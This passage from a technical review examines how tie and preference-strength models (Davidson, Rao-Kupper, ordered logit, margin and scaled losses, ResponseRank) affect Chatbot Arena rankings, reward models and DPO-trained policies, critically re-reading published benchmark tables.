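Chatbot Arena has far more data per pair than any of these sports. Ameli and colleagues analysed 1,374,996 votes on 129 chatbots, and 20.4% of the votes were ties. The votes covered 3,455 pairs, with an average of about 400 votes per pair. The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models with a single tie parameter mispredicted the frequency of ties by more than 10%.

To fix this, the researchers gave each pair of chatbots its own tie parameter. Estimating 3,455 unrelated parameters would invite overfitting, so they built each one from the two chatbots involved:

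tie parameter for i and j = g_i · φ_j + g_j · φ_i.

The model learns a short list of numbers, g, for each chatbot. Each φ is a list of the same length that the researchers fixed in advance. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Longer lists let the tie rates follow more complicated patterns. Ameli and colleagues believe that this extension is new. The factored construction may be, but Cattelan describes item-dependent thresholds that Henery used in 1992.

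With 20 tie parameters per chatbot, the errors in the fitted tie rates fell by a factor of about 100. These errors were measured on each chatbot's overall share of ties in the data used for fitting, which a model with that many tie parameters can match almost by construction. The researchers also ran a much harder test, fitting the models to 90% of the votes and predicting the other 10%. The table shows the error in the number of ties per pair, and the last column shows the KL divergence from the observed shares of wins, losses and ties, multiplied by 100. Numbers are comparable within a column.

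| Model | Tie parameters | Tie error, data used for fitting | Tie error, held-out votes | Divergence, held-out votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rao-Kupper | one in total | 103.5 | 67.4 | 3.16 |
| Rao-Kupper | 1 per chatbot | 99.2 | 74.3 | 3.31 |
| Rao-Kupper | 10 per chatbot | 23.1 | 32.1 | 3.17 |
| Rao-Kupper | 20 per chatbot | 16.8 | 66.4 | 4.14 |
| Davidson | one in total | 109.8 | 70.0 | 3.28 |
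| Davidson | 1 per chatbot | 90.1 | 42.7 | 2.76 |
| Davidson | 10 per chatbot | 25.7 | 31.4 | 2.95 |
| Davidson | 20 per chatbot | 17.2 | 73.4 | 3.42 |

On held-out votes, using ten parameters per chatbot roughly halved the tie error, but with 20 the benefit disappeared. The divergence, which gives rarely compared pairs the same weight as common ones, was lowest for the Davidson model with one parameter per chatbot. So the tie rate varies between chatbots in a way a model can learn, but this reduces the tie error by a factor of about two, not a hundred.

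The choice of model made little difference to the order of the leaderboard. Ameli and colleagues compared rankings from 30 models, including versions of Bradley-Terry that drop or split ties. The lowest Kendall correlation between any two rankings was 0.96, so even those two put 98% of chatbot pairs in the same order. The top places were the most stable. Whether a model allowed the chatbots' performances to be correlated affected the ranking more than how it treated ties. The agreement is reassuring if only the order matters, but a rank correlation cannot detect whether a model stretches or compresses the differences between scores.

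### What a tie between chatbots means

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, doubt that a tie means two chatbots are equally good. They replayed three sets of arena votes in order, predicting each vote from the current ratings before updating them. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were ties. They then repeated this without updating the ratings after ties, but still included ties in the votes to be predicted. Accuracy rose on average under all four rating systems, by a relative 0.5% to 3%. For example, the accuracy of Bradley-Terry ratings for search chatbots rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping the same number of updates at random did not help.

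To see when ties happen, the researchers also had a language model score 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity from 0 to 5. Ties were 37% more likely than average on prompts with a difficulty of 0, and 35% more likely on prompts with a subjectivity of 0. If a question is easy or has one right answer, both chatbots tend to get it right. The gap between the chatbots' ratings hardly mattered. Ties were rarer only in the tenth of votes with the largest gaps, by 4% to 11%.

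This last result is weaker evidence against the usual tie models than it looks, because the Davidson model predicts nearly the same tie rate for moderately unequal chatbots as for equal ones. If equal chatbots tie a third of the time, the model predicts a tie rate 97% as high when one chatbot wins 64% of the votes that name a winner, and 90% as high when it wins 76%.

The gain from skipping ties may also come partly from how the rating systems score them. Under the Davidson model, dropping ties leaves D correct, while counting them as half-wins shrinks it. The results fit this explanation. Elo counts ties as half-wins and gained the most (3.0%). TrueSkill, which Microsoft built to match video-game players, has a threshold for draws and gained the least (0.5%). Tang and colleagues suggest instead that Elo gained the most because it does not track uncertainty.

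Either way, their finding is about chatbots, whose ratings average over many prompts. Two chatbots of very different strength can give equally good answers to "What is the capital of France?". A reward model scores individual answers, so for those two a tie is the correct label and D should be close to zero. The prompt still affects how often ties occur, so a single tie parameter will be too low for easy factual prompts and too high for creative ones. In Glickman's model, a high tie rate would also raise the estimated quality of both responses, even if the question was merely easy.

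### Voters who become harder to please

Visitors to Chatbot Arena can vote for an ordinary tie or vote that both responses are bad. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026; a different group from the one that put tie likelihoods into DPO) studied 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 between chatbots that did not change. "Both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% of the whole sample. For the same pair of chatbots, their share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it rose by a similar amount when the researchers followed the same voter over time. The share of ordinary ties stayed level. The stronger chatbot's share of the votes that named a winner also stayed level in 2024.

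An analyst who merges "both are bad" with ordinary ties would therefore see the tie rate rise even though neither chatbot had changed. A single tie parameter for the whole period could not capture this increase, but the direction of preference seems stable enough to pool across months. The study has no grades of preference, so it does not show whether the threshold for "much better" also drifts.

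In Chen and colleagues' model, a voter chooses "both are bad" when the better response falls below a personal standard. Unlike a grade, this label therefore depends on the level of the rewards and could supply the zero point that comparisons lack. The drift shows that this zero point moves. The researchers removed most of the movement by estimating each month's change from votes on other chatbots, which reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A developer could make a similar correction by having annotators judge the same set of pairs every month.

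### A case where the treatment of ties hardly matters

In Vienna, 303 students compared six universities and had no preference in 487 of their 4,454 answers (11%). When Cattelan modelled these answers with a threshold instead of splitting them evenly between the two universities, London's score rose only from 0.982 to 0.998, and the ranking stayed the same. The standard errors fell by about 5%, as they would have with roughly 10% more data.

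The students' backgrounds mattered far more. When Cattelan added language skills to the model, good Italian raised Milan's score by 1.00, about 60 times the change in London's score, and good French raised Paris's score by 0.65. The estimated chance of preferring London to Paris is 46% for a management student who knows English and French well, compared with 61% for students in general. With ties this rare, an analyst would learn more by accounting for the judges' backgrounds than by refining the tie model.

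### From matches to reward models

The improvement that G-Elo gets from goal margins is a poor guide to how much annotators' grades would improve a reward model, because a grade is an opinion, whereas a goal margin is measured. Everyone agrees that a 3–0 win is a win by three goals, and the analyst decides where one grade ends and the next begins. Margins can still mislead, as when a losing ice hockey team replaces its goalkeeper with an attacker in the final minutes, which is common, and then concedes a goal into the empty net. Szczecinski suggests counting such a win as a narrower one. With human judgments, each annotator decides where the boundaries between grades are. The thresholds therefore have to be estimated from the data and can differ between annotators, and no single label can be checked against an objective record.

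Sports and chatbot data also contain much more repetition than reward-model data. A Premier League team plays 38 matches a season and a pair of chatbots in the Arena data has about 400 votes, while most responses in reward-model data have one comparison. That is too few to estimate a separate tie parameter for each pair of responses. A developer could still have the network predict the tie parameter from the prompt's text. The probability of a tie would then depend only on D and the prompt, so the same likelihood would also work in DPO.

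Glickman's US Open data suggest that prior information matters most when comparisons are scarce. He fitted every model twice, once starting from the players' ratings before the tournament and once ignoring them. The earlier ratings improved the fit by about 10,000 points, compared with 837 for letting draws and the white advantage vary with strength. Each player had only eight games, so most of the model's information about a player came from the earlier ratings. A reward model has even less direct evidence, because it must score new responses that have no comparisons at all.

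## Have likelihoods for grades produced better reward models?

Reward models trained with the ordered logit predict annotators' grades better than those trained with hand-adjusted losses, but they are only slightly better at picking the preferred response, and not in every test. There is less evidence about chatbots trained with these reward models, and most of it comes from ties labelled by an AI model or an automatic score. Afsharrad and colleagues tested the ordered logit on real grades but did not use the resulting reward models to train a policy.

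### What developers found with margins and weights

Meta tested the margin loss on the helpfulness reward model for Llama 2. Without a margin, the model agreed with annotators on 62.5% of the test pairs. The smaller set of margins raised this to 63.0% and the larger set to 62.9%. With the larger margins, accuracy on "significantly better" pairs rose from 79.1% to 80.7%, while accuracy on the weakest grade fell from 54.5% to 54.3%. The margins also split the rewards into a high and a low cluster, as one would expect from a loss that favours larger differences between rewards. Meta noted that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a change.

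For Llama 3, Meta removed the margin term from the reward model's loss because it helped less as the amount of data grew. This fits the theory that, if annotators follow the ordered logit model, grades mainly reduce the number of labels needed.

Wang and colleagues compared the plain, margin and scaled losses by training a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 6,766 pairs from HelpSteer2. They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs in four categories and averages the four category scores. One category, Chat-Hard, pairs a good response with a great one. For the last two columns of the table, they started from a model already trained to predict the separate helpfulness ratings.

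| Loss | RewardBench | Chat-Hard | RewardBench, from ratings model | Chat-Hard, from ratings model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 91.5% | 80.3% | 92.7% | 82.9% |
| Margin | 91.5% | 78.5% | 93.0% | 83.8% |
| Scaled | 92.7% | 83.5% | 93.7% | 85.7% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the scaled loss makes the best use of the grades. It beats the plain loss by 1.2 points in one case and 1.0 in the other. Even if all 2,985 pairs counted equally, a score near 92% would have a standard error of 0.5 points. The comparison also gives only one score per loss, without repeated runs. The better starting point raised the plain loss's score by 1.2 points, as much as the larger of the scaled loss's two leads. I take the result as mild evidence for the scaled loss and no evidence for the margin loss.

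### The ordered logit against hand-adjusted losses

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models from three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on HelpSteer2 and on HelpSteer3. They compared the three hand-adjusted losses with the symmetric ordered logit, an ordered logit with free thresholds, and the all-threshold loss. They evaluated the reward models on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model detects subtle errors without being swayed by style. The table compares the symmetric ordered logit with whichever hand-adjusted loss did best.

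| Data and base model | RewardBench, ordered logit | RewardBench, best hand-adjusted loss | RM-Bench, ordered logit | RM-Bench, best hand-adjusted loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 84.3% | 80.2% (margin) | 65.1% | 65.7% (margin) |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 77.9% | 80.0% (scaled) | 64.7% | 63.0% (scaled) |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8% | 80.7% (soft-label) | 63.7% | 62.7% (soft-label) |
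| HelpSteer3, Llama | 80.7% | 80.5% (soft-label) | 67.6% | 67.3% (scaled) |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 74.9% | 75.6% (scaled) | 60.1% | 62.0% (margin) |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 76.4% | 73.0% (scaled) | 61.5% | 60.9% (margin) |

The symmetric ordered logit scores highest of the six losses in seven of the twelve comparisons. On average it leads the scaled loss by 1.8 points, the margin loss by 2.0 and the soft-label loss by 4.3. Its average lead over whichever of these three hand-adjusted losses does best in each comparison is only 0.2 points. This is a harsh standard, because a developer does not know beforehand which of the three will do best.

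All of these scores come from single training runs with the same random seed. The paper's label-noise tests give some idea of how much scores can vary between runs. In one test, the researchers randomly moved a share of the HelpSteer2 labels up or down by one grade and retrained the Llama model.

| Share of labels moved | RewardBench | Reasoning category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 84.3% | 80.4% |
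| 25% | 82.8% | 77.1% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 76.4% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.6% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 88.1% |

The best score came from the run with the most noise. Since noise should not help, much of the variation is presumably due to chance. The standard deviation of the five RewardBench scores is 1.5 points, about as large as many of the differences in score between losses.

Afsharrad and colleagues call this noise "systematic" and write that the learned thresholds absorb it. But random moves up and down largely cancel out, whereas a cautious annotator would move every label towards the middle. The test therefore provides little evidence about annotators who use the scale differently. It does suggest that the exact grade matters little for ranking. A move of one grade can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverses a preference.

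Replacing labels with completely random ones did more damage. RewardBench accuracy fell to 80.4% with a quarter of the labels replaced, 75.7% with half, and 53.2% with all of them. The researchers did not test the other losses on noisy labels, so these results don't show whether the ordered logit tolerates noise better than those losses.

Free thresholds did worse than symmetric ones in ten of the twelve comparisons, by 3.5 points on average. Unstable training seems a likelier cause than overfitting, since free thresholds add only three parameters and there were 8,677 training pairs. When the penalty on the thresholds was weak, the thresholds stayed steady for long stretches and then jumped, and the rewards became less reliable during the jumps. Afsharrad and colleagues excluded checkpoints from the jumps when they chose which checkpoint of a model to test.

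The all-threshold loss, which also had free thresholds, averaged 68.0%, compared with 67.6% for the free ordered logit. The free thresholds, rather than the loss itself, may therefore explain why it scored lower than the symmetric model.

### The missing baseline

The main results leave out plain Bradley-Terry, although it is the usual choice. It appears only in a comparison of error sizes. On RewardBench, the plain model scored the worse response higher in 433 pairs, by an average of 3.827. The symmetric ordered logit did so in 282 pairs, by an average of 0.501. Afsharrad and colleagues describe the drop in the average as an 87% reduction in the severity of errors.

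The two averages are in different units. The plain loss doesn't stop rewards from spreading out during training, while the penalty on the thresholds keeps the ordered logit's rewards in a narrow range. The plain model's average error is 7.6 times the ordered logit's, and its largest error is 8 times as large (about 20, compared with about 2.5). A change of unit alone would produce similar ratios like these. Dividing each model's errors by its own typical reward difference would allow a fair comparison.

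The number of errors doesn't depend on the unit, but 282 is hard to reconcile with the main results. Given the sizes of RewardBench's categories, the symmetric ordered logit's scores imply nearly 400 errors, so 282 probably comes from a different checkpoint. The same calculation gives at least 519 errors for each of the three hand-adjusted losses, with the same base model and data. If the counts are comparable at all, ignoring the grade worked better than adjusting for it by hand.

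### Predicting the grade

The ordered logit has a clearer advantage in predicting which grade annotators chose. Afsharrad and colleagues froze each reward model trained with a hand-adjusted loss, then fitted thresholds to its reward differences. They tested all the models on 448 pairs from HelpSteer2.

The paper does not report how well a trivial rule would do, but this can be worked out from the grade distribution that Wang and colleagues published for the same data. The first row of the table shows the result for a rule that always predicts zero, if the 448 pairs have the same grade distribution as the whole data set.

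| Method | Exact grade | Within one grade | Within two grades | Average error in grades |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always predict zero | 22% | 55% | 83% | 1.40 |
| Scaled loss, thresholds fitted afterwards | 10.9% | 37.1% | 44.0% | 2.67 |
| Margin loss, thresholds fitted afterwards | 16.1% | 48.7% | 59.6% | 2.18 |
| Soft-label loss, thresholds fitted afterwards | 12.9% | 47.8% | 78.1% | 1.73 |
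| Symmetric ordered logit | 29.7% | 72.5% | 92.9% | 1.06 |

The ordered logit beats the trivial rule on every measure, so it has learned something about preference strength. The other three models do worse than the rule on every measure. This is true of the soft-label model even on the training pairs used to fit its thresholds, where it predicts the exact grade only 14.7% of the time.

Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that thresholds must be learned together with the rewards. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table, because their procedure fitted thresholds without converting the reward differences to units of the judges' noise, a step the ordered logit requires. More than half of the scaled model's predictions were wrong by at least three grades, as if its reward differences were far too large. Fitting a common multiplier for D as well might close much of the gap.

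The ordered logit also overfits. After five passes over the data, it predicts the exact grade for 60.2% of the training pairs, twice its rate on the test pairs. Afsharrad and colleagues report that about 55% of predictions on HelpSteer3 are exact and about 85% are within one grade, but they measured this on validation data and do not report how often each grade occurs in it.

### Finer labels from a simulated crowd

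Liu, Pan and colleagues tested how much reward models gain from finer labels when the labels satisfy the wisdom-of-the-crowd condition exactly. They used a 27-billion-parameter reward model as the true judge of about 80,000 pairs of responses. They drew labels on scales of two, three and five grades from its probability that response a is better. They then trained two small models with the soft-label loss, five times for each scale. The table gives average RewardBench accuracy.

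| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Win or lose | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three grades | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five grades | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| The exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain comes from adding a middle grade. On new pairs from the same source as the training data, all the scales were about equally accurate (93.3% to 94.0%). The repeated runs make this experiment more reliable than most, but human grades may not meet the condition that the simulated labels met.

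In a second experiment, Liu, Pan and colleagues kept the total at 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties, which they counted as half a win. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed until every pair was a tie, when it fell to chance or below. With 75% ties, only 8,192 pairs had a winner, yet the Llama model scored 77.5%, compared with 76.6% without ties. The Gemma model scored 82.4%, compared with 83.2%.

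Ties changed the predicted probabilities far more than the ranking accuracy. On held-out pairs, the Gemma model trained without ties had a cross-entropy loss of 6.48, while guessing 50% for every pair would give 0.69. The same model ranked 93.6% of those pairs correctly, so it must have been far too confident about the size of the differences. With 25% ties in the training data, the loss fell to 0.60 and accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. This is the strongest experimental evidence that near-equal pairs help a reward model learn the size of D, even when they add little to its ranking.

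Liu, Pan and colleagues argue that reward modelling does not need the Rao-Kupper model, because a reward model does not have to predict ties and the extra parameter needs tuning, which would get harder with five grades. The ordered logit avoids this tuning because it can learn its thresholds during training. Half-win labels clearly helped in this experiment, but the researchers did not compare them with a tie likelihood.

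### Strength from agreement and response times

Annotators may reveal the strength of a preference without choosing a grade. For example, they tend to answer faster when the choice is easy, although some people are faster than others. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compares such signals only within groups where they mean roughly the same thing, such as the judgments of one annotator.

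Their method sorts the comparisons in each group from the strongest signal to the weakest and places an imaginary item with a score of zero at the end. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of this ranking. For two comparisons with reward differences D₁ and D₂, where the first seems stronger, the probability is

exp(D₁) / (exp(D₁) + exp(D₂) + 1) × exp(D₂) / (exp(D₂) + 1).

With D₁ = 2 and D₂ = 1, the likelihood is 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49. The imaginary item keeps both differences positive. A group with only one comparison gives the plain Bradley-Terry loss, so a developer can mix pairs that have a strength signal with pairs that don't. The method uses only the order of the signals, so it needs no thresholds.

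However, the formula is not a proper likelihood for the labels, because the probabilities of the possible results can sum to more than 1. Two comparisons have eight possible results, since either response can win each comparison and either win can be the stronger one. When all the rewards are equal, the formula gives each result a probability of 1/6, for a total of 1.33. The total falls to 1.22 when both reward differences are 1, and approaches 1 as they grow. The loss therefore favours smaller differences than a proper likelihood would, whereas the margin loss favours larger ones.

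This pull may explain why rankings based on random numbers beat plain Bradley-Terry on held-out pairs from MultiPref, the data set with four annotators per pair. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute this result to a regularising effect of the loss. The random rankings did not help on RewardBench 2, a newer test set.

The researchers ran each method on MultiPref with 30 random seeds. Ranking pairs by how much the four annotators agreed raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points over plain Bradley-Terry, and matched Bradley-Terry's accuracy with about 30% fewer pairs. Ranking by the annotators' own grades, "slight" or "clear", raised accuracy by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.414). Using response times worked poorly, perhaps because annotators also had to fill in categories and justifications.

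The comparison with agreement is slightly unfair to Bradley-Terry, because the ranking method had information from all four votes while the plain loss had only the overall winner. A better baseline would be the Bradley-Terry likelihood of a three-to-one vote, which is simply s(D)³ × s(−D). The small gain from stated grades is harder to dismiss, given the 30 seeds. But the grades had only two levels, and the method could use them only when the same annotator had given both.

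In simulations with known rewards, Kaufmann and colleagues measured the correlation between the absolute values of the true and estimated reward differences, which does not depend on the unit of reward. Their method achieved a higher correlation than plain Bradley-Terry and needed 61% to 83% of the data to match it.

### Policies trained on grades and ties

Wang and colleagues also used their three losses in DPO. The resulting chatbots performed almost equally well on three automated tests, each with a GPT-4 model as the judge.

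| Policy | MT Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| Plain DPO | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| Margin DPO | 8.58 | 41.1 | 52.6 |
| Scaled DPO | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 |

Wang and colleagues say that the scaled loss performs best and that this shows the importance of modelling strength. But the AlpacaEval scores have standard errors of about 1.7, and the Arena Hard scores have margins of error of nearly 3 points. All three policies did worse than the starting model on Arena Hard. The researchers tuned the drift penalty separately for each loss, which would hide any uniform change in the unit of D. Reinforcement learning with their best scaled reward model reached 85.0 on Arena Hard, but the main comparison doesn't include an equivalent run with a plain or margin reward model.

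Liu, Ge and Zhu had no human data with ties, so they used two large language models, Llama and Qwen, to label which pairs in HH-RLHF had equally good responses. Llama labelled 847 of the more than 160,000 pairs as ties, and Qwen labelled 3,553. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on mixtures of tied and untied pairs, once with plain DPO and once with the Rao-Kupper likelihood. The language model that had not labelled the ties judged the results. The Rao-Kupper version won more often as the share of ties rose, and it won well over half the time when the data consisted only of ties.

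That last result is better evidence about plain DPO than about the tie likelihood. In DPO, the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so every D starts at zero, where the slope of the tie loss is also zero. A policy trained only on ties therefore never changes. Its wins show that plain DPO made the model worse by training it on arbitrary winners from equal pairs.

The researchers also fixed v at 5, which implies that equal responses tie two-thirds of the time and that responses as far apart as D = 2 tie 38% of the time. The two labelling models marked 0.5% and 2.2% of all pairs as ties.

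They also tried their correction for forced choices on the same model. The resulting policy won 55.8% of decided comparisons against plain DPO with Llama as the judge, and 53.7% with Qwen. Because the correction as printed makes the fitted differences smaller, the policy may simply have benefited from staying closer to its starting point.

Chen and colleagues tested tie likelihoods on translation from Chinese and French into English, and on summarising Reddit posts. They generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality metric. They treated the best and worst translations as a pair with a clear preference, and the two with the closest scores as a tie. For the summaries, they first trained a model with ordinary DPO, then labelled the pair with the smallest reward difference for each post as a tie.

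The best policies trained on ties with either tie likelihood performed about as well as the best from ordinary DPO without ties, but drifted less from the starting model.

Chen and colleagues also measured the reward differences on held-out Chinese sentences. The last column of the table gives the spread of D among tied pairs divided by its average among clear pairs, so the unit cancels out. This ratio should be small. The figures are for a drift penalty of β = 0.1.

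| Training | Average D, clear pairs | Standard deviation of D, tied pairs | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 | 13.2 | 1.6 |
| DPO, ties entered as wins | 2.4 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Rao-Kupper, with ties | 2.9 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Davidson, with ties | 4.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

Ordinary DPO gave tied translations reward differences as large as those for clear pairs. Training with the tie likelihoods fixed this, but training on the same ties as wins did not. The tie models also separated clear pairs from ties with 73% to 74% accuracy, compared with 60% to 65% for DPO trained only on clear pairs. The task was easier than judging real data because the researchers left out all the pairs between the two extremes. They also used the same measure to choose the training translations and to score the final ones.

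Outside language, Kaufmann and colleagues trained policies for three simulated robots and a driving task, using the true difference in return as the strength signal. The rankings generally improved both the reward models and the policies, but with five runs per setting, many of the gains were within the margin of error.

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, replace grades with a second kind of comparison. They show a judge two preferences, such as a over b and c over d, and ask which is stronger. If the first is stronger, the loss is

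−log s(D₁ − D₂),

where the current value of D₂ serves as the margin for D₁. Training changes only D₁, since it could otherwise lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. Like the margin loss, this loss never pushes D₁ down. To stop the margins from exploding, the researchers cap them and compute them with a slowly changing copy of the policy.

They tested the method in DPO with six seeds, on data in which language models had scored each response. Of two preferences, the one with the larger score difference counted as stronger. One version used every preference as the stronger one equally often. Its accuracy on test pairs was about 8 points higher than the nearest rival's, and it even beat a margin loss that used the score differences directly.

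The other version drew pairs of preferences at random, so strong preferences were more often the stronger of the two, much as they count for more in the scaled loss. This version had lower accuracy, but its reward differences correlated best with the score differences, and its policy produced the better responses. A developer who chose between the two versions by test accuracy would have picked the worse policy. When a language model judged the strength of preferences directly, the researchers tested only the random version, which improved the policy's responses but not the reward model's accuracy.
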